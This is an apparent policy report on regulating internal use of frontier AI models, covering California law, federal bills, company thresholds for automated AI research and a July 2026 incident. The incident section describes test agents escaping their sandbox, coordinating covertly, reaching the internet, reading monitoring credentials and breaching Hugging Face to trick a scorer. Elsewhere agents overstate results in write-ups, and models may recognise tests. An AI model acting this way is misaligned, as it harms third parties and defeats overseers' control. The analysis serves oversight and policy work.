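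If a law required a review after 10²⁴ operations of internal use, a company could calculate when it would reach that limit. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to process each token, so the company would reach the limit after 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 2.5 × 10¹² tokens. At 50 billion tokens a day, this would take 50 days. The company could not argue about the meaning of "extensively", but a program that summarises meetings would reach the limit just as fast as an agent with access to the training cluster. A sensible law might use both criteria and require a review at whichever comes first.

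Because models change, Kwon and Casper suggest new assessments when tests reveal a worrying ability, when the company gives the model a specified kind of task, or when a pattern of incidents appears. Companies could also keep continuous, auditable logs of modifications. To address the lack of information, regulators could demand the underlying test data and keep it confidential, as they do in banking and nuclear power.

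These remedies need credible penalties. Kwon and Casper mention fines proportional to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing new models until the company complies internally. The ban would put strong pressure on a company whose income depends on its next release, but very little on one that had decided to sell nothing.

### California's first year, and its next step

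There is little public evidence on how well SB 53 works. California's first annual report on incidents is not due until January 2027, and it will contain only anonymised totals. The summaries on internal use are exempt from public records requests.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies choose and disclose their safety practices, and the government checks their claims. The report argues that California still needs better evaluation, fuller information on serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely.

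ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that advocates AI regulation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation fears that the regular internal summaries will become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Both criticisms are plausible, because officials can check little in a summary without test data and may stop reading quarterly summaries that contain nothing new.

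In September 2026, California passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires AI companies to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Newsom then moved towards the kind of law he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes his September order as reviving parts of SB 1047. In November his administration recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the recommendations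 would also cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

The recommendations also include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". This resembles the context-based rule that Newsom wanted in 2024, but the dangerous setting is now the AI company itself. The definition would need to be more precise, because a company could argue that a human had contributed if one employee approved each training run after glancing at the agent's plan.

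None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. Moses points out that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028, unless two thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent.

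### Two federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

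Kwon and Casper show how the bill's definitions undermine this power. The duty to take part covers anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which might well include a private research agent. But the bill enforces the duty by forbidding the company to deploy the system, and it defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that never released the system could ignore the evaluators without breaking that prohibition. The department would also have to know about the system before it could ask for the weights.

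The bill therefore addresses the right hazards but with the wrong sanction. Congress could correct this by prohibiting non-compliant developers from using such a system as well as releasing it, and by requiring them to register when training starts.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

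Classifying systems by their traits is the purest form of hazard-based regulation. A ban on building systems with certain traits applies whether or not the systems have customers, so it covers internal use. Such a ban works only if the traits are specific enough for a company to test for during training, and if the tests work on a model that may behave differently when it detects a test. According to the headline of Reason's article, the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. If the traits are that common, the ban does not separate the most dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

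### Regulating the company

Another proposal, entity-based regulation, places duties on the company instead of on a model or a use. The law would select companies by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and require them to maintain adequate security, internal controls and risk management for everything they build. Governments supervise banks in a similar way, whether or not a bank has launched a dangerous new product.

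SB 53 already regulates partly at the company level. It uses a model's training compute to decide whether a company is a frontier developer and the company's revenue to decide whether it is a large one, and then requires company-wide governance. But it applies only if at least one model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a company trained five specialised models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and had them work together as research agents, their combined training compute would be 3 × 10²⁶, three times the threshold, but SB 53 would not apply because none of them would be a frontier model. A test based on the company's total spending would count the five models together, as the Seveso Directive's summation rule adds up small stocks of different toxic substances.

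For internal use, the main advantage of a spending test is that nobody has to decide when an experiment becomes a deployment. The company is supervised before it trains the model and while its engineers change the model every day. The test would also cover well-funded companies with no customers, which SB 53's revenue test misses. Spending is fairly easy to audit because companies already keep accounts of their research costs.

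Spending is an even less direct measure of hazard than compute. A car maker may spend billions on driver assistance that could never help anyone build a weapon, while a small team with stolen weights or a much more efficient training method may spend very little on a far more dangerous system. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models can also be dangerous, applies equally to a test based on spending.

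The spending test can determine which companies must allow inspections, but inspectors still need capability tests and a description of each agent's permissions to decide which systems to examine first. Giving every spreadsheet assistant the same scrutiny as the agent that runs the training cluster would waste time and might hide the important system among hundreds of harmless ones.

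## Company thresholds for models that can do AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary framework with rules for AI that does AI research, a use that the AI Act's list leaves out. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company plans further safeguards. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, because of what it expected from future models.

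### Why AI research is a hard case

An agent that does AI research works in a setting that looks harmless. It writes code, reads results and starts experiments on its employer's machines. Any harm comes later, through the models that the research produces, so lawmakers who list dangerous uses based on past injuries will tend to leave out AI research.

Models that can do AI research can make more dangerous models arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that faster AI research could make all the other dangers it tracks, including biological weapons, develop very quickly. Legislatures don't speed up to match, so if the pace of AI progress doubles, a law that takes two years to pass has to deal with what would once have been four years of progress.

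But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and new ideas tend to get harder to find, so the acceleration may soon run into a limit. METR recently investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion, which is that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version. A limit may well exist, but there is little public evidence that it is close.

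A research agent can also pass its flaws on to its successor, even without any harmful intent, because it may write the successor's training code, generate its data and grade its answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made one model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model also came to favour owls, but only when both models had started from the same base model.

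Deliberate sabotage is less plausible, since many copies of a model would have to pursue the same hidden aim without any of them revealing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that such pervasive, severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models as less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company.

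Finally, agents can produce more work than people can review. If ten engineers can each read 20 code changes carefully in a day, they can review 200 in total. If agents propose 4,000 that day, the engineers must leave 3,800 unread or make the agents wait. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

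As in a HAZOP, AI could do much of the reviewing, but it might miss the same flaws as the agent it reviews. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind safety assessments, because those systems might have manipulated the research.

### Where the three companies draw the line

Anthropic will consider its threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). In the second, the company observes or expects improvement in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate sustained before AI gave such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

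Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their product grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

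The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the first if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

These thresholds are far apart. A company whose agents had tripled its rate of progress would have passed Anthropic's threshold and presumably Google DeepMind's first one, but would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

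| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Whether models could replace its research staff, or whether AI has doubled the rate of progress | How much a model helps researchers; at the higher level, whether it outdoes them or speeds progress fivefold | Whether AI use has sped up progress; at the higher level, whether a model could replace a research team |
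| What starts the duties | The company's own finding that it has met the threshold | A decision to deploy a High model; for a Critical one, reaching that level during development | A planned release or large-scale internal deployment |
| Whether internal use counts | Yes, if the model poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports | Always at the Critical level; the company also tests significant agents that it uses only internally | Yes, if it is on a large scale |

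None of the three companies exempts research, and an exemption would make little sense because the thresholds are about research. In this respect, the frameworks are closer to the rules for genetics laboratories than to the AI Act.

OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development "irrespective of deployment plans", the clearest statement on internal use in any of the frameworks. But the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI has not defined these safeguards. Under the framework, the company must halt further development until it has specified them. This rule is strict as written, but OpenAI would have to write the missing standard when it had the most to lose by waiting. The essay also notes that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking dangers, but nobody outside the company tested it for self-improvement.

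Google DeepMind writes a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds, and in September 2025 it began doing the same for large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the research levels. This practice comes closest to the procedure for genetically modified microbes, although no authority has to consent.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including, at a minimum, any model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may do a great deal of work in that time. Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, but it conducts that review itself.

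These promises have uncertain legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under that law, but Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, and its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A company could therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating the framework that California can enforce.

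### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, sorted models into its AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The levels originally referred to both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 they referred only to safeguards. This brought them closer to the biosafety levels that inspired them, which describe laboratories rather than organisms.

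The promise to pause was always qualified. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level if it could not immediately provide the safeguards a model needed, but the policy still required those safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped this approach. Its new policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it lacks. It also remains free to pause in other circumstances.

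Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. A law that bound every developer would solve this real problem. But a laboratory that handles Ebola may not remove its airlock just because a laboratory abroad has none. Anthropic borrowed the idea of levels from biosafety, where an outside authority can often refuse permission for the work. Without such an authority, only the commitment to pause gave Anthropic's levels similar force.

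Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI research. Since March 2025 it had had two, a lower one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the new policy replaced both with a single, higher threshold. Anthropic accepts that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

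Anthropic has since rewritten the definition twice. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it addressed a case in which human ideas are running out, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but agents bring it back up to the old rate. AI would then have doubled the company's progress compared with what it would have been without AI. Anthropic would still not consider its threshold met, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

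That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but it means the threshold covers only one of the three dangers. The agents in this example do a large share of the research, so they have just as many opportunities to pass on flaws or produce more than people can review. The policy's first test might still cover them, but only once they could replace the entire research staff.

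### Meeting a threshold by forecast

A developer cannot measure a model's research ability directly. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. In one, the model did open-ended research and wrote a report. Another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

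Such tests are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Developers therefore turn to other evidence, such as staff surveys. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it criticised the company's survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

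By the summer, Anthropic was close to its threshold. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

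The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. According to Mowshowitz, METR's broader estimate of the acceleration ranges from about 1.3 to 3. A threshold of exactly two is still useful because it forces the company to make a decision, but it would be a mistake to treat a company at 1.97 as much safer than one at 2.03.

Anthropic's documents for investors show how its position changed. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and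 the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

A forecast is the right basis for a threshold like this one. A model can be benchmarked only after the research that produced it is done, so a company that waited for the scores would act late. However, only the company has the information needed to make the forecast. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects that acceleration.

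Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" in November. Its policy lists ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, better attacks on its own safeguards, and an "eyes on everything" state in which the company logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for problems. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a goal in October, ahead of schedule, on attacking the filters that stop people from using Claude to make chemical and biological weapons. The logs matter much more than these filters for a research agent inside the company, since they could show what the agent did to the next model.

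### How much research do the models do?

The published measurements seem to disagree:

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of the company's AI research and development that Claude led in August, under human supervision | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Share of research tasks given to agents that they completed unaided in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46%, up from 23% in March |
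| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Share of the gain from a recent human training method that each model could match with a method of its own | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Claude Fable 5 |

Anthropic's figure, from its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, is an estimate that uses ratings by its own models. It can therefore cover far more work than people could read. But the models may apply a different standard than the researchers do for what counts as leading a piece of work, and averaging their ratings would not remove an error they all share.

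OpenAI's figure, from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, combines kinds of work in which agents performed very differently. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they grow more confident and assign harder work, the success rate could fall even as the agents become more useful.

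Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a much harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked each model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the model had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, fell far short, and overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

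All three results can be true, because finishing parts of a project is much easier than finishing the whole. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the whole project unaided is 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. If a researcher repairs the failures, the same agent does nearly half of the project. In reality failures are not independent and agents can try again, but the difference remains large. An inventor also has to choose the right project, which OpenAI's researchers had done before handing over a task.

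METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is harder to reconcile with the 26%. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35. Commenters on a post by the METR researcher Kwa discuss the same limit for programming. If half of a researcher's time goes to work that cannot be sped up, even instant coding can at most double their output.

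In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in the opposite direction, from the doubling to how much researchers would have to speed up to achieve it. Cotra also works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Anthropic's example, in which computing power and algorithms each triple in a normal year, illustrates her reasoning. Together they give a ninefold gain, so doubling the overall rate means a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve by 81/3 = 27 times, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

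Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra allows for the rate only doubling, which would take four times as much. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

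The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same tripling would need only 3^(1/0.7) ≈ 4.8 times the labour. The staff reports don't settle the matter either, since METR's own research has shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Still, even a factor of four would be far above 1.35. If METR is right about the doubling, and right that automation is its main cause, Claude must be greatly speeding up the 74% of the work that people still lead. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor measure of how much the company depends on AI.

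### One model in two companies

Two hypothetical companies have the same model. At the first, 200 researchers ask it questions in a chat window and run every experiment themselves. At the second, 5,000 copies work as agents that choose experiments, start training runs, write most of the data for the next model and can edit the code that monitors them.

The model has the same weights at both companies and would get the same score on any standard test of research ability. OpenAI's test for a superhuman research scientist would also put it in the same class at both companies.

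But suppose the model makes a serious mistake about training once in every 1,000 decisions. In the first company, each researcher asks it for five such decisions a day, for a total of 1,000 decisions and about one mistake, which does no harm unless a person acts on it. In the second company, each agent makes 20 such decisions a day, for a total of 100,000 decisions and about 100 mistakes, many of which will go straight into the next model.

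Measuring the rate of progress, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do, could distinguish the two hypothetical companies, but only after the agents had changed the results. It could also mislead, because the first company might double its rate of progress by buying more chips, while the second might let its agents do nearly everything and improve no faster than before.

A regulator has to know a model's ability, how much work it does and what permissions it has. The share of research that AI leads would not be enough on its own, because an agent that leads a quarter of a company's research inside a sealed test environment can do less damage than one that leads 2% of it and controls the scheduler. Ability limits how clever a mistake or a deception can be, while the amount of work and the permissions determine how far its effects can spread.

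Anthropic's policy already contains a threshold of this kind, separate from the one for automated research. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that are at least moderately capable of acting on their own and of deception. Anthropic expects it to apply mostly to systems inside major AI companies in the near term. The second company would clearly meet this threshold, but the first might not.

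This seems to be the best definition of the problem in any of the three frameworks, but it is as open to argument as the word "extensively" in SB 53. A company could make it more precise by naming permissions, such as the right to start a training run above a certain size without human approval. Engineers can check whether an account has such a permission in a few minutes, faster than anyone could assess research ability.

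### Proposals to disclose and measure internal research

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment. They would test models before and during internal use, set rules on who and what may use them and for what purposes, and create a board to oversee these decisions. They would also share critical information with selected outsiders, including governments, and plan with them for emergencies.

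The rules on who may use which model are the most useful part, because they put a company's permissions in writing, where an auditor can check them. The board is less convincing on its own because, like the security team in Mylius's scenario, it might lack the authority to insist on a shutdown.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives government a larger role. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), Acharya and Delaney point out that companies use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them, which makes the systems attractive to foreign spies and saboteurs. They want the industry to learn from nuclear and biological research. Under their proposal, the US government would evaluate more internal systems and give companies intelligence and help with their defences. The companies would gain protection in return for openness, which gives them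 a reason to take part. But they would have less reason to report misbehaviour by their own AI agents, because intelligence about foreign spies does not help with that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, published a framework in October 2026 that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give Washington a closer look at this work. Of the three proposals, it most directly addresses the case of the two companies because it covers use as well as ability. Companies also could not rewrite a disclosure duty as they can a voluntary framework.

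METR's investigation shows how hard it is to publish such information. Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of access, including internal data on training and forecasts for a future model. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers accelerate. The public therefore has to take the conclusion on trust, but Anthropic's concern is legitimate, since publishing how to double the speed of AI research would spread the hazard that the disclosure is about.

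Confidential reports to a government body with technical staff would largely avoid this problem, but they would have to contain more than the summaries California already receives. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear inspectors work on site and have live access to monitoring data. Someone inspecting an AI company would not need to copy its training methods to confirm how many agents it runs or what they are allowed to change.

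Whatever form the reports take, companies should not decide what to count. One company might say that AI led a project if an agent chose the experiments, while another might say so only if nobody corrected the agent. A regulator could avoid many of these disagreements by asking for quantities that computers already record: the computing power that agents use for research, the number of training runs they start without approval, and the proportion of their code changes that a person reads. A company could still inflate the last figure by having staff approve hundreds of changes an hour while barely reading them, so inspectors would also need to check how long each review took.

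## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: an unreleased model that breached another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attack came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The model did damage to another company even though it had no customers and no official list covered its use.

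### Ten weeks from the first message to the disclosure

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service and to reach the internet. They did this during training in May and June and again during the tests in July. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.

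METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents could already produce the hidden texts without solving the tasks properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

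The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's own security monitoring tools. OpenAI (2026) also found that they used four accounts on four other services. The company reported no effect on its customers' data.

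Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the breach:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message in the shared service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service; security staff rebuild it and the tests resume |
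| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know what the internal team had seen in May. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

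OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the research model. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now monitors agents' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then its most advanced model outside the research programme. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

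### When each classification would have imposed duties

The classifications in the earlier sections give very different starting dates for the research model:

| Class | Trigger | Earliest date on which duties would have begun |
|---|---|---|
| Model above a training-compute threshold | Training starts | June 2026 at the latest, and probably earlier |
| Model with a dangerous tested ability | A test result reaches the threshold | Probably July, during the tests that led to the breach |
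| System with a listed high-risk use | The company puts the system into service for that use | Never |
| Model on the market | The company first supplies the model to customers | Never |
| Hazard present on the site | The company has the model, or plans to train it | Before training |

OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. That description doesn't give the model's training compute, but a compute threshold low enough to cover Sol would probably have covered the research model too. A compute threshold is useful here because the company could apply it before anyone knew what the model would do.

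Training compute doesn't explain how the model became so dangerous in July, though. The agents that drove the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and the message board let them combine work from separate tests. A single copy of the model running for a few minutes would have been far less likely to break into anything, despite having the same training compute. A summation rule like Seveso's, applied to agents that can communicate with one another, would have come closer to measuring this hazard.

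Classifying AI systems by tested ability has a weakness in this case, because the test was the dangerous activity. OpenAI ran it partly to decide which safeguards the model would need. Duties that begin only after a company has the results cannot protect anyone during the test.

The rules for genetically modified microbes avoid this by giving an organism a provisional class based on its parent. OpenAI could have classed the research model by comparison with Sol. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reports that by 26 June the US government had restricted Sol and two Anthropic models to approved partners because of the danger of cyberattacks. A provisional class based on Sol would have put strict precautions in place about two weeks before the breach, and earlier if OpenAI had relied on its own knowledge of Sol.

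The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include testing a model's hacking ability. Adding AI research to the list might not have covered the July incident unless lawmakers had worded the provision to include tests, because the agents were the subject of an experiment and were not being used to do research.

The research model also has no market placement date, because it was unreleased. Sol complicates this because agents running on it reproduced part of the attack and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI would have had duties for Sol once it was on the EU market, but those duties would not have covered the research model, which did most of the damage.

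Pistillo's strongest argument for covering internal models, based on Recital 97, doesn't fit this case well because it depends on the company having put a system into service for its own use. A model that is only being tested is not yet doing useful work. Under Kwon and Casper's distinction, this testing was development, not internal deployment. A law whose duties began with internal deployment might therefore not have covered the incident either. The same applies to California's requirement to review risks before a company uses a model "extensively" internally.

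A presence rule would not depend on any of these distinctions. Like Seveso III's rule on runaway reactions, it would be based on what could happen if the test environment failed. It was foreseeable that a model built to match or exceed Sol could break into other companies' computers. But an inspector cannot measure a model's hazard by weight, as with chlorine, so applying a presence rule before training would still require a proxy such as planned compute or the abilities of the model's predecessor.

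### Was the breach reportable in Europe?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, though Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that it is unclear whether the company had to. The breach took place about three weeks before the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, MLex (2026) reports, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered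 them insufficient.

Several lawyers think the Act's exemption for research and testing before market placement puts the incident outside the Office's authority. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* similarly points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market. The European Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as market placement and that it would assess each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

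Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes into the real world. He is right about what the law should do, but the Act's text offers limited support for his argument. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on real servers. However, the Act defines such testing as gathering data about a system's intended purpose, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape. Even without the exemption, the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had placed the research model on the market.

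It is also uncertain whether the breach was a "serious incident". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The breach most plausibly qualifies as serious harm to property, if a court accepts that compromised servers and stolen code meet that description. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but these do not bind courts.

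Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Sol's part in the attack is one circumstance that may not recur. If every agent had run on the research model, OpenAI could have argued more strongly that the incident involved no model within the Act's scope, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been about the same.

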